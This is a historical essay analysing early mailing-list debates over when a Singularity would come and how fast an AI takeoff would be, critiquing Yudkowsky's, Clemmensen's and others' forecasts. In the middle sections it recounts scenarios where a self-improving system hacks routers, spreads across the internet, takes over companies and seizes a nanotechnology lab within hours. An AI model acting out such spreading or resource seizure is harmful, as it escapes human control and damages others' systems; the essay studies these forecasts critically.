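Human-level AI arrives in the same year in every row, and the first row is Yudkowsky's series. At k = 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, as in Hanson's example of the self-improving engineer, so the AIs only keep Moore's Law going. That still makes computers a thousand times faster in twenty years. When k is close to 2, small changes in it greatly affect how long the full series takes. Raising k from 1.5 to 1.9 makes it take five times as long.

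In principle, we can work out k from history. If doublings kept taking two years, k is the factor by which the designers' total effort grew from one doubling to the next. Yudkowsky assumed that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced Moore's Law, which makes k equal to 1.

Damien Sullivan, another list member, told Yudkowsky in September 1998 that the minds designing the chips had not been constant. Like Hanson, he pointed out that computers were already helping engineers to design better ones. He doubted that anyone could build the current chips in two years, or perhaps at all, without the previous ones. If the designers' output doubled with every generation of chips, then k is 2. Sullivan expected AI designers to continue the pattern and did not see why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

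Hanson similarly argued that many more people worked on computer hardware than fifty years earlier, but the doubling time had not changed in proportion. He also doubted that hiring twice as many next year would make progress twice as fast. He had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. They would have been useful because the length of the full series depends heavily on how fast research effort grows. The series would take about five years if effort grew by 10% a year (k = 1.21), but a century if it grew by 40% (k = 1.96).

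Headcount is a poor substitute for speed, though, because two engineers have to divide the work and explain it to each other, while one engineer who thinks twice as fast does not. So adding people may do less for progress than speeding them up would, and Hanson's comparison may make k look higher than it is. Yudkowsky returned to Sullivan's point years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, asking how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had to use computers from 1998. He said he couldn't answer, but thought it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to fall back to the 1998 level. If so, better computers had not made the engineers much faster, and k could be well below 2. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky eventually made "returns on cognitive reinvestment", of which k is a crude measure, the key issue for the idea of an intelligence explosion.

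Factories add the kind of physical delay that Kelly described. Suppose making the chips takes three months of every two-year cycle, and this part never shrinks. Ten doublings then take six years instead of four, and speed never becomes infinite because no doubling can take less than three months. Speed still increases a thousandfold in those six years, so the change is fast by ordinary standards even though the objection rules out infinite speed.

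### A least-case argument

Yudkowsky answered Hanson's objections the same day, saying that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human designers. But he defended the scenario as a "least-case argument". It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, so he expected the real takeoff to be faster.

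Hanson told Yudkowsky that the scenario might be much too optimistic in other ways, and that it needed defending against those criticisms before it could count as a lower bound. He was right, because an estimate that leaves out factors that would speed up the takeoff is cautious only if it doesn't also leave out factors that would slow it down, such as a value of k above 1.

Hanson added that this was by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages. Yudkowsky declined to supply a better one. He wrote that he could draw a growth curve from Eurisko's runs, past trends in computing power and the history of economic revolutions, but that it would be a "statistical lie" and he had enough confidence in his rough models. For the reasoning, he referred Hanson to a longer page, *Singularity Analysis*, subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses" (Yudkowsky, 1998).

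Eleven days earlier, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) had already written of the essay that he had got "large chunks of it wrong". He had been sure that superintelligences would be ethical and that he would therefore survive, but he no longer thought his survival followed from their ethics. None of the mistakes he described there concerned the date or the series.

Yudkowsky himself expected an earlier date and a faster takeoff than the essay's arithmetic gives. He told the list that building a transhuman AI would take five years, assuming a brain's worth of computing power. With much less, using a substantial fraction of the internet of the time, he thought it would probably take ten. Counting from 1998, that gives 2008, long before 2035. He also expected the Singularity within a year of the AI, whereas the series gives four. The series supports neither estimate, and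 his only stated basis for the second was what he called an amateur's grasp of fast hardware.

He concluded that humanity's resources were already sufficient, even if every field but his own stopped advancing, and that "we passed the point of no return in 1996." Clemmensen had based his whole forecast on the same idea.

### Clemmensen's hours and weeks

Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, expected the Singularity to begin when a technological entity became "modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human". By intelligence he meant technical creativity. Such an entity could begin recursive self-improvement at once. Progress would remain finite, but it would be so fast that there was "no effective difference" between it and infinite progress. He called his talk of exponential curves an analogy, not even a non-rigorous model.

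He considered nanotechnology, genetic engineering, brain implants and AI as possible routes. He thought AI research had been disappointing and still had major gaps, so he bet on a partnership between a computer system and one or more people. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions. The computer would store, search and calculate, and show the results as moving pictures, as fast as a video game such as *Doom*. Developers could build this system in small steps, each useful on its own, without a breakthrough in the science of the mind.

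Once the partnership existed, Clemmensen expected it to grow in three phases:

| Phase | What the entity does | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Rewrites its own programs and spreads until it makes the best use of all the computers it can reach, probably the whole internet | "A few hours at most" |
| Machinery | Takes over companies, orders automated machine tools and adds more computers | A few days to three weeks for a human-level mind, perhaps only hours for this one |
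| Nanotechnology | Builds machines that can assemble almost anything | Impossible to predict |

This is a hard takeoff by nearly any definition. Clemmensen also claimed that in its first hour the entity could discover whatever humanity would discover in the next five years, which would make it about 44,000 times as productive as all human researchers combined. He did not explain how he chose the hour or the five years.

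*Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) reproduces a story in which he imagined the first night. At two in the morning a student, probably at MIT, connects a decision-support program to a database about software engineering and asks it to improve itself. It works, and the student uses the new version to improve the operating system and then his hacking tools, and takes over the workstations in his dormitory. By about four he is breaking into the campus routers. By six he is running on the whole Web, and by the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

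Yudkowsky's series takes years because each doubling in it needs faster computers, which somebody has to design and build. Clemmensen's first phase takes hours because the entity changes only its software, copies it onto machines that people have already bought and connected, and doesn't need to order anything until the second phase.

### The premise of sufficient hardware

The first phase works only if the computers of the day can run a superhuman system. The essay assumes they can, since the entity begins on the internet's existing machines. When Clemmensen wrote that "today's hardware probably suffices", he meant the equipment that connects a person to a computer. He thought existing screens and virtual-reality displays, a joystick and a microphone would do. He stated the assumption about computing power explicitly in a message to Yudkowsky in January 2002. People had built a "substrate"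 with all the resources a superintelligence needed, he wrote, and a person or a small group could make the single missing breakthrough without warning.

This premise supports an early date because nobody has to wait for better computers, and a programmer might find the missing software at any time. It also supports a sudden takeoff, because the hardware for the first burst of growth will already be in place when the software appears. If the first superhuman system instead needed every computer in the world just to run, it would arrive later and have no spare computers to spread to.

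Better programming tools also affect both the arrival date and the speed of takeoff, and here Clemmensen did keep the two questions apart. He wrote that such tools would help determine how fast the entity improved once it existed. He gave a separate reason for valuing them, which was that they would make the entity arrive sooner.

But neither an early date nor a sudden takeoff follows from sufficient hardware alone. An early date also requires the missing software to be easy to find. Clemmensen called software "the hard part". He surveyed decision support, one of the main components, by searching AltaVista, and wrote "I don't know a whole lot about this area." Somebody could agree with him about the hardware and still expect the breakthrough in 2050, with the entity spreading through the internet just as quickly.

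A sudden takeoff requires that rewriting software can still bring large gains. Clemmensen recognised that this growth ends once programs make the best possible use of the available machines, but he didn't estimate how far it would go before then. He made his best argument in July 1998, when he told the list that the productivity of software and hardware development was "horrible" and that people were still taking "baby steps". This is a fair reason to think large improvements were possible, but it doesn't show that a program could find them in an afternoon. Bryan Moss, who was arguing with him, suspected that developers would need something like AI just to keep software growing at its current rate. If so, the extra ability would only maintain that rate, as it does when k is 2.

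The human partner causes another difficulty. Clemmensen included people so that nobody would have to solve AI first, which supports the early date but slows the takeoff. A person who approves one decision every five seconds can approve 2,880 in four hours, and those would have to cover redesigning the system and spreading it across the internet. For the takeoff to last only hours, the computer would soon have to make nearly all the decisions itself, which would require the abilities that Clemmensen said computers lacked. He thought the entity might eventually decide to drop its human component, but not that it would have to do so on the first night.

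He offered even less support for the second phase. He estimated that a human-level mind would need between a few days and three weeks to buy companies, send them designs and receive working machine tools. He cited no factory that had delivered a new kind of machine that quickly. More's objection about money and the cooperation of other people applies fully here.

Broderick reports that Hanson called the idea of the internet waking up "wishful thinking", since computers had been joining the network for years without any conspicuous takeoff. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Clemmensen was predicting a threshold, and nothing dramatic need happen below it. But for the same reason, nobody could use the internet's growth to show that the threshold was close.

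### Where 2006 came from

Clemmensen's essay places the Singularity in the "near future" but gives no year. In a later statement to Broderick, he predicted that a self-improving superintelligence would emerge on the internet within ten years of his writing the essay, "before 1 May, 2006". Clemmensen (2001), in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, told the Extropians list that he had made the prediction in 1996 and still believed it. Both statements give 2006 as the latest date, not the most likely one.

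He also told Broderick that it was "illogical" for anyone to agree with him. He reasoned that technology was advancing exponentially or faster, so most of the change needed for the Singularity would come in the last year before it, and a forecaster ten years away would see very little of that change. Broderick thought the date preposterous but found this argument persuasive.

Broderick's argument is weaker than he thought. If a technology doubles every two years, only 29% of its final level comes in the last year. The share is 37% if it doubles every eighteen months, and passes half only if the doubling time is less than a year. Even if most of the growth comes at the end, the date can be predicted. Yudkowsky could calculate the dates 2035 and 2021 because an exponential curve with a known doubling time reaches a given level on a known date. His dates could still be wrong if his inputs were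 wrong or the trend changed.

In Clemmensen's other model, only one breakthrough is missing. Like Bostrom's version of that idea, it provides no trend to extrapolate. Clemmensen argued that the breakthrough would need to be smaller each year as computers improved, which is a reason to expect the chances to rise over time. But a date would require estimates of how large the breakthrough had to be in 1996 and how quickly that size was shrinking, and he made neither. In his January 2002 message he called the ten years "arbitrary" and 2006 "a guess, but it is not completely ridiculous."

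## Yudkowsky's "The Plan to Singularity" (2000): a deadline and a separate case for a fast takeoff

Clemmensen got both an early date and a sudden takeoff from the same premise, that the world already had enough computers. Four years later, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) argued for the two separately. It based the date on a race against another technology and the speed of the takeoff on a claim about how well an AI could reprogram itself.

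In "The Plan to Singularity", Yudkowsky laid out a plan for bringing about the Singularity. A small group would publish an AI architecture as open-source software, businesses would adopt it as a programming tool, and the resulting industry would supply much of what a seed AI needed. When he announced the plan by email on January 1, 2000, he wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." In the document he wrote that 2005 would be preferable, and that he was giving a probable deadline, "not the most likely date".

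### A race against nanotechnology

The deadline was the arrival of molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined as machines that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky projected that if nobody intervened, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. In an exchange in January 1999, he had argued that deterrence would fail because a country could develop such weapons with less visible warning than nuclear ones, would gain more by using them, and would do better by striking first. A nuclear power that felt threatened might then attack before its rival was ready. He was less sure of the details, and admitted in the plan that he found the descent into war hard to visualize. According to a later forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he predicted in 1999 that the catastrophe would occur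 between 2003 and 2015, and he put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology at 70% or more.

To judge which technology would arrive first, he estimated a date for each in what he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". Each date assumes that progress continues at its present pace and that no other technology on the list arrives sooner. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, or perhaps earlier.

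These forecasts are conditional, and reading them as a single timeline gives odd results. In August 1999 den Otter, another list member, asked why uploading would take 25 years longer than nanotechnology, since he thought nanotechnology would make uploading easy. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, replied that the 2040 date for uploading assumed no nanotechnology. If nanotechnology did arrive, he expected uploading about four years later. He expected military nanotechnology within three months, so the deadline for AI came almost as soon as nanotechnology arrived.

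Yudkowsky gave little support for his estimates. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015 in a 1995 magazine article, adjusted it to 2012 based on other experts' guesses, and moved it again after news of breakthroughs and investment. He had relied on a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle for his uploading date of 2040, but Den Otter pointed out that the paper didn't contain that date. Yudkowsky looked again and agreed, though he still seemed to recall the date from somewhere, and he put it in the plan unchanged. He gave no derivation for the AI date, and wrote that he might explain his numbers on another page someday.

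With AI ten years behind nanotechnology, Yudkowsky concluded that somebody had to speed it up. Uploading was too far behind to catch up. His figures also explain why he preferred 2005. Before the last revision, he gave nanotechnology a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015. If the remaining 35% splits evenly, nanotechnology has about a 17% chance of arriving before 2007. Shifting the curve two years earlier to fit the new midpoint of 2010 gives it the same chance of arriving before 2005. A seed AI finished at the start of 2005 would therefore have about a five in six chance of arriving before nanotechnology, while one finished in 2010 would have only an even chance. Elsewhere in the plan, he wrote that the deadline increasingly looked more like 2005, which he called "damned tenuous".

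The 2010 target therefore depends on Yudkowsky's estimate for nanotechnology, not on his estimate of how long AI would take to build. If he had expected AI in 2050 at the current rate, the deadline would still have been 2010, but he would have needed to save forty years instead of ten.

### Four years of schedule and six of remainder

The plan also includes a schedule for meeting its deadline, though Yudkowsky called all the development times "wild guesses". The first project was a programming language called Flare, which he hoped to release within six months to a year. Meanwhile, he would design the first version of the AI architecture, Aicore. It would do something impressive two or three years after he handed Flare over to other programmers, and be ready for business use a year after that. He did not expect many users before four years had passed, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt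 "a touch unrealistic".

Yudkowsky reasoned that if the project could get an AI industry going within four years, the remaining six of the ten years should be enough for everything else. That work included two more versions of the language, two more of the AI, a compiler able to understand and rewrite its own code, and the seed AI itself, which he considered the deepest research project humanity would ever face. He expected the compiler only after Flare and Aicore had been around for a few years, which would use up a good part of the six. He didn't schedule these later stages because he thought doing so would be pointless.

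So the schedule offers some support for the first four years and almost none for 2010. Yudkowsky was more confident in the plan than in its dates. He thought an institute with a couple of dozen people might miss both 2005 and 2010, but "given unlimited time" could probably reach the Singularity without more money.

### A target, a plan and a forecast

Suppose a village expects its river to flood in April. April is the target date for finishing a flood wall because that is when the flood is expected. The plan is a list of jobs and how long each should take. The forecast is the mason's private estimate of when the wall will really be finished, which may well be June.

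Yudkowsky distinguished goals from forecasts. While starting work on the plan in June 1999, he told the list that a futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals. He also made forecasts. In January 1999, he wrote in *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that it should all be over, "one way or the other", by 2025, with 2005 as the minimum and 2040 as the maximum. That range covers human extinction as well as success. In October 2001, he gave a narrower range for the Singularity alone and said that he was exposing himself to a public test.

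| Written | Date | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | 2025, at the earliest 2005 and at the latest 2040 | Forecast of a Singularity or extinction |
| January 2000 | AI in 2020 | Conditional forecast, at the current rate of progress |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| January 2000 | Four years, then six | Plan |
| October 2001 | 90% chance of 2005 to 2020 | Forecast of a Singularity |

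In an appendix on choosing between futures, Yudkowsky argued that the value of an action depends on how much it changes the probabilities, not on how high they are. It can therefore make sense to work towards a date that one doesn't expect to meet. If a project raised the chance of having a safe superintelligence by 2010 from 2% to 10%, it would very probably still miss the target, but anyone who believed that the alternative was nanotechnological war would have a good reason to start.

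Yudkowsky's target is still open to criticism, because it would have been pointless if nanotechnology was not coming or if no amount of effort could have produced a seed AI by 2010. Nobody had built one of Drexler's self-copying machines by 2010, so the estimate behind the deadline was too early. The schedule was never tested, because the new Singularity Institute soon dropped the idea of starting an industry, and in January 2001 Yudkowsky moved the date to 2008.

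### The sharp rise near human level

Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in a part of the plan called "Transcendence". As a self-modifying AI approaches human intelligence, it becomes able to redesign its own architecture to run more efficiently. This makes it more intelligent, and it redesigns itself again. Evolution did not work on human brains in this way, so Yudkowsky saw no reason for an AI's progress to level off where ours did. He also argued that Cro-Magnons, by which he meant modern humans, are better programmers than Neanderthals. Reaching human intelligence should therefore bring a sharp jump in an AI's programming ability and, because it programs itself, in its intelligence.

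He had worked out the mechanism in *Singularity Analysis* (1998). In that account, Yudkowsky related three quantities: intelligence, computing power, and efficiency, which is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power. In the short term the power can't grow beyond some maximum, so the loop runs through the other two. In symbols, let

r = (efficiency gained per unit of intelligence) × (intelligence gained per unit of efficiency)

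Yudkowsky called it a bottleneck when r is below 1 and the gains die out, as in the chain-reaction comparison he used in 2007. The gains start to sustain themselves when r reaches 1, which he called the Transcend Point.

He expected r to be too low until the AI understood how programs are designed. Before that, it could only refine what it already had, and he noted that Eurisko could not program new domains for itself. Afterwards, it could write itself new abilities. It would also combine human-like judgment with a computer's speed, like a chess champion who could pause for a fraction of a second to have a computer examine a million positions. The result would be "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards", starting somewhat below human level and passing it rapidly. He called his claim that this was the last bottleneck "just a guess".

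He took More's doubts about the jump seriously. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, and he conceded that this might mark a universal bottleneck where an AI would stop too. He replied that a genetic process wires the human brain, and that this process is far less intelligent than the person it produces. The human plateau may show where this process gets stuck, and an AI that understands its own design is not in the same position. This is a good answer to More, but it only removes a reason to expect r to be low at human level, without giving a reason to expect it to be high.

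### Neanderthal programmers

Only the comparison with Neanderthals could provide that reason, and it is too weak. Yudkowsky called it a historical fact that we are better programmers than Neanderthals, but they had no computers, so his claim is a plausible guess about how well they would have programmed.

Even if the guess is right, it only covers how much programming ability a given increase in intelligence brings. The loop also depends on how much intelligence better programming brings, and neither species has ever tried to improve itself by programming. Even a brilliant programmer may be unable to make the next improvement.

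The comparison is also limited because Neanderthals were at or below our level. At most, it shows that ability rises steeply up to that level. Yudkowsky's argument required the steep rise to continue until the AI was considerably smarter than a person, and nobody had an example of that.

Modern humans had their brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote a program, because programming also took mathematics, electronics and many books. An AI could start with all of that knowledge, and it might be able to use it long before it reached human level in general. This is especially likely for the AI Yudkowsky wanted, which would have a special sense for code, comparable to human vision. It might be a superb programmer while it was still very poor at most other things. It would then make the easy improvements to its own code early, and there might be few left by the time it matched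 people in other areas. A sudden jump could still happen, but this comparison doesn't show where.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might be wrong. If so, the project would have to "grit our teeth", announce that it had a human-equivalent AI and hope for the best. He thought this improbable, but in *Singularity Analysis* he had described how it could happen, in an explanation that depended on computing power.

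- If human programmers write more efficient minds than evolution did, an AI might match a person with a tenth of the brain's computing power. It could come early, perhaps on the internet of 1998. But it might have no spare hardware and no further tricks, and stay at human level through two or three doublings of computing power. He put the upper limit at ten years.
- If human programmers are much worse than evolution, even a crude AI might need a hundred times the brain's power. It would have to wait for better computers. Once it had made itself as efficient as a brain, though, its old intelligence would occupy 1% of its hardware and the other 99% would be free.

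In this analysis, an AI that arrives early has a slow takeoff and one that arrives late has a fast takeoff, whereas singularitarians usually pair an early arrival with a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky said nobody knew how much computing power a seed AI would need, so he could not tell which case applied.

### Hours to weeks

The plan gives no figure for how long the AI would take to pass human level. The closest it comes is Yudkowsky's suggestion that the project might need to rent a supercomputer for "a few days and a couple of million bucks". He presumably expected the important part to be over in that time.

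Yudkowsky's famous short interval starts after superintelligence arrives. He imagined a superintelligence with a small laboratory containing a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected it to develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, or at least a couple of hours and at most a couple of weeks. A few hours after that, tiny machines spread around the world would be ready to disable nuclear weapons.

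Like Vinge's month or two, this interval begins when the takeoff is already over. Kelly's objection about slow physical processes applies most strongly to this part of the argument. If the design needs fifty rounds of making and testing a molecule, and each round takes a day, the work takes fifty days however fast the designer thinks. To finish within two weeks, the AI would have to get nearly everything right by calculation. Yudkowsky did not argue that it could, and he wrote that he was not a nanotechnology expert and "could be totally off base".

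### Changing one argument and leaving the other

The arguments for the deadline and for a fast takeoff share no premises. The deadline depends on nanotechnology arriving around 2010, leading to war, and being harder to speed up than AI. A fast takeoff depends on an AI being able to redesign itself, with each gain leading to others at least as large. If nanotechnology isn't due until 2060, the deadline moves fifty years later, but a self-modifying AI still quickly passes human level whenever somebody builds one. If each gain leads to others only half as large (r = 0.5), the takeoff is slow, but nanotechnology is still a danger in 2010.

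Yudkowsky himself described a Singularity that would be late but still sudden. He thought a nuclear war probably wouldn't wipe out humanity but would set it back ten or fifty years, after which people would face much the same race between AI and nanotechnology. He considered storing AI research somewhere it could survive the war, so that the next civilization would start with an advantage. He expected a seed AI to behave the same way despite the delay.

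### Why he needed both

Although the arguments are independent, the plan only works if both are right. Superintelligence has to exist before anyone can use nanotechnological weapons. In the notation used above, with N for the year nanotechnology arrives and w for the time it takes to turn it into weapons:

H + D < N + w

If N is the start of 2010 and w is three months, human-level AI can arrive as late as March 2010 when takeoff lasts two weeks. If takeoff lasts ten years, human-level AI must arrive by March 2000, two months after Yudkowsky announced the plan. A slow takeoff would have left the deadline unchanged but made AI useless for meeting it.

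A fast takeoff also made being first decisive. Yudkowsky wanted at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe. A month's lead is worth very little if takeoff lasts thirty years, but if it lasts days, the leading project may finish before the others start, and its AI can then stop them from building weapons. Expecting a sudden takeoff is therefore a strong reason to hurry and choose an early target, but it isn't evidence that AI will come early.

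The other link was his belief that a small group could make the difference. On September 1, 1999, Yudkowsky told the list that the first transhuman AIs would arrive in 2020 at the current rate, and that speeding them up took only a desktop computer, a compiler and "an excellent mind". Later that day, he explained that 2020 was when he thought AI researchers would succeed "if I'm not running things". He wanted it done by 2005, which more or less implies that he thought his leadership could bring the date forward by fifteen years.

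The same belief makes a sudden takeoff easier to imagine. If six programmers can build a seed AI, then an AI as good as those six can take over all the work that produced it. But if the work takes an industry of fifty thousand people, one human-level AI adds only one more worker, and it has to become far better or make a great many copies of itself before it matters. The original plan fit awkwardly with a sudden takeoff because Yudkowsky wanted an industry, believing that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. By April 2001 he had added a note that a private research team might manage it after all.

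Even so, a small project doesn't guarantee either result. The right six people might not meet until 2070, and their AI might get stuck.

### The same story in the 1999 emails

In his emails, Yudkowsky often discussed the arrival date and the takeoff speed together without saying that they needed different arguments. In January 1999 he wrote that humanity's main hope was a "quick kill" via AI. The phrase covers both an AI project finishing before the nanotechnologists and a program becoming a superintelligence overnight.

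Yudkowsky's August message to den Otter discusses dates based on current rates of progress, then the nanotechnology race, and ends with a guess that self-improving AI makes "a sharp snap from prehuman to posthuman intelligence". He found this speed reassuring because, with luck, the early stages would be too stupid to be a major threat, the final ones too intelligent for anyone to control, and those in between too brief to be a problem. Vinge, by contrast, had hoped for a soft takeoff because he thought it would be safer.

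Two months later, Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, gave a "hoped-for timeline" for the Singularity. Little happens until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, asks to use the world's spare computers for one day. The seed AI starts running on January 8, 2008. At nine in the morning, Eastern time, it gets past its last bottleneck and begins rewriting itself. By ten it has taken control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, and by eleven its machines are multiplying in the atmosphere. The Singularity takes place at two in the afternoon, five hours after the AI begins rewriting itself.

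The five hours fit his views about takeoff, though they are at the very fast end of the range he allowed in the plan. The year is harder to explain, because that same autumn he gave 2020 as the date for AI at the current rate and 2005 as the date he would like. January 2008 is the ninety-ninth month after October 1999, so he may have chosen it to fill the hundred months in the subject line.

Bryan Moss joked that "nothing much happens" meant Yudkowsky doing all the work. Yudkowsky answered that he meant no new technology would be big enough to disturb the world order. So his hoped-for timeline has eight years without disruptive nanotechnology, after which the AI invents it in a single morning.

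## How dates moved and became labels on the mailing lists, 2001 to 2003

In October 1999, Yudkowsky's hoped-for timeline put the Singularity in January 2008. By January 2001, 2008 was also his estimate. That month he told the Extropians list about some positions he had changed over the years, including when the Singularity would occur, which had "moved from 2025 to 2008."

Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, welcomed the news. Jim Fehlinger was a programmer who had been reading Yudkowsky's web pages since 1997. He remembered the date moving from 2035, when he would be 83, to 2025 and then to 2008, before he would have retired or paid off his mortgage.

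He didn't believe it, though. For 2008 he expected ten-gigahertz processors, gigabytes of memory and somewhat faster networks, and he didn't see how those could produce a Singularity, even if someone connected every computer on the planet. He hoped instead for a new kind of hardware, such as molecular or three-dimensional circuits. He asked whether Yudkowsky was relying on such hardware for "the 2008 runaway", or on a software breakthrough that used slightly better machines.

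Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, replied that computing power would not be a problem. He expected clock speeds to double between four and five times from the 2 gigahertz of chips due at the end of 2001. He put the result at about 20 gigahertz, although four doublings would make 32. Clock speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz in the middle of the decade, though chips kept improving in other ways.

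### Four reasons for seventeen years

Yudkowsky told Fehlinger that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" past the expected date. He gave four reasons for the change.

The main one was that he thought he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself. He had once pictured the whole human race networking its computers for the job, but now he thought a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary PCs, would be enough. This affects the date, because nobody has to wait for a worldwide effort. He didn't mention takeoff speed, but this could affect it too, since an AI that fits on a cluster can spread to the rest of the world's computers.

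Hal Finney pointed out a difficulty with such spreading in May 2001. An AI might need the internet's resources to become superhuman, but be unable to exploit them until it was superhuman. By Finney's account, Yudkowsky answered that the AI only had to be superhuman at designing software. Yudkowsky added that his original remark had been about whether there would be a "Slow Singularity", which people can discuss without a date.

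His second reason was a lower estimate of the computing power that human-level intelligence requires. Neurons are slow, firing at most about 200 times a second. Yudkowsky argued that the brain uses so many of them in parallel mainly to do at once what a faster machine would do in a series of steps. He wrote that a spreadsheet would also need massive parallel power if it ran on a 200-hertz processor. (A 1-gigahertz chip completes five million cycles for each cycle of a 200-hertz processor.) He therefore cut his estimate by "three or four orders of magnitude", a factor of a thousand or ten thousand.

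His old estimate was 10^17 operations a second, which he had expected computers to reach in 2025. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the thousandfold cut brings that date forward by 15 years, to 2010, and the ten-thousandfold cut by 20, to 2005. The new date of 2008 falls between them. Yudkowsky didn't present this calculation, but his second reason alone could account for the whole revision.

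The same cut in the brain estimate could have implied a faster takeoff instead of an earlier date. If the software proved so difficult that human-level AI still came in 2025, the computer he had expected to run one mind that year could run between 1,000 and 10,000. The earlier AI arrived, the smaller this hardware overhang would be, and the less it would speed up the takeoff.

Third, nanotechnology had moved "waay faster" than he expected. To a lesser extent, so had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of ideas about the Singularity. Progress in cognitive science and AI is straightforward evidence for an earlier arrival, but progress in nanotechnology is more ambiguous. In "The Plan to Singularity", nanotechnology set the deadline for AI, so faster progress was a reason to hurry but not evidence that AI was any closer. Nanotechnology would bring AI forward if it provided better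 computers, but it would then also shorten the takeoff, because an AI could use it to build more computers.

Finally, Yudkowsky used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, the American state pension, but now he asked when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. The answer to the old question is a year by which the Singularity will almost certainly have happened, while the answer to the new one is the first year in which it is a serious possibility. Someone could answer 2020 to the first and 2005 to the second without changing his mind. Chris Hibbert, another list member, read the new question this way, as a request for a "conservative" estimate of when to finish one's major projects. The change of question may explain part of the move, though it is not evidence about date or speed.

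### "Where is the beef?"

Samantha Atkins, a software engineer, asked where Yudkowsky had written any of this up. She wanted development plans and a plan for funding and staff. She also wanted evidence and "hopefully some peer-review" for the argument about the brain.

Yudkowsky answered that he had said only that he thought he knew how to build the AI, not that he had produced a full design, raised the money or hired engineers. All of that took time, he said, though his design document had become much more detailed. He said he wasn't making a career out of the new brain estimate, any more than he had out of the old one. He saw his responsibility as picking what seemed the best argument and making his best guess, "whether peer-reviewed or not." The next steps, which he didn't date, were to get tax-exempt status, work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start, find the money and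 the engineers, and begin.

Hibbert thought Samantha Atkins was being too critical, since somebody had only asked Yudkowsky for his reasons and he had listed them. Atkins replied that very strong claims about "what is coming when" need some evidence, and that a project due to deliver so much in "a mere 7 years" should have some visible engineering. She also told Yudkowsky that he was betting his strategy on these arguments and that the stakes were the highest imaginable, so as many competent people as possible should examine them.

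She was right about this. People are entitled to private hunches, but Yudkowsky was planning an institute's work around his, and the two reasons that moved the date most depended on his own judgment. Her demand, though, covered only the date and the project. Even a complete budget and schedule up to 2008 would not have shown how long the takeoff would last.

### The price of an engineer

In the same discussion, a contributor who signed as "nde_plume" addressed the two questions separately. The contributor thought that someone with enough money could have built a computer network to match the brain in the 1950s, so the important moment was when computing became cheaper than an engineer's thinking.

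The calculation starts from Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain and then discounts it. An engineer works about a fifth of the time, spends half of that communicating, and uses perhaps a tenth of the brain for conscious thought. Two further halvings allow for the inability to think about several things at once and for a brain designed for "picking berries, and spearing rabbits":

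10^14 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10^11 operations a second

At $80,000 a year, such an engineer provides about 100 trillion operations per dollar. A $500 computer board running for three years provides about 180 trillion. So raw computing power was probably already cheaper than engineers in January 2001, which nde_plume considered a precondition for the Singularity. The other requirement was software, and nde_plume called guessing when it would be ready "a crap shoot".

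The second argument, which was independent of the first, was that the takeoff would not be very short. Nde_plume objected to the four-year series of doublings from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay because design is only one part of making a better computer. Once a design took less than a day, refitting the factory would take most of the time, and that would still require people and capital. Nde_plume thought only molecular nanotechnology could remove the need for them, and found the idea of giving it to an AI "a little frightening".

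### Names for schools of thought

In October 2001 Yudkowsky asked the Extropians list, as an exercise, to pretend that everything they did with their lives had to be finished by 2008 to do any good. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj objected that it would take six years just to persuade a small group to form a working platform. Yudkowsky replied that the exercise was practice, and that he had never said his horizons stopped at 2008. He said he could also plan for 2020 and could imagine a delay until 2030 or 2040, though he thought such a delay very improbable.

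Spike Jones, another list member, then suggested naming the schools of thought about "the expected time frames". The existing terms he thought of, "hard take-off, gradual, The Spike", mostly describe speed. He asked what to call people who made no plans more than eight or ten years ahead, and people like himself who expected "about 50 more years before a hard takeoff singularity". Jones had mixed up terms for speed with terms for timing, but his own forecast kept the two ideas separate, since he expected a sudden Singularity that would not arrive until around 2051.

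Yudkowsky, exasperated, told everyone to repeat after him that knowing how to plan for an eight-year cutoff did not mean he could plan only for that. He thought Jones had mistaken a planning exercise for the limit of his expectations.

Clemmensen answered the question about names by writing that the list's members were fairly quantitative, so they "stratify primarily by projected date of the event". He put himself at 2006, Yudkowsky at 2008 and most "mainstream" projections between 2020 and 2050, with the newer ones closer to 2015 to 2020. He called himself a "radical singulatarian" because his date was so early. These labels followed the date rather than the speed of takeoff, so someone who expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence in one afternoon in 2040 would be mainstream.

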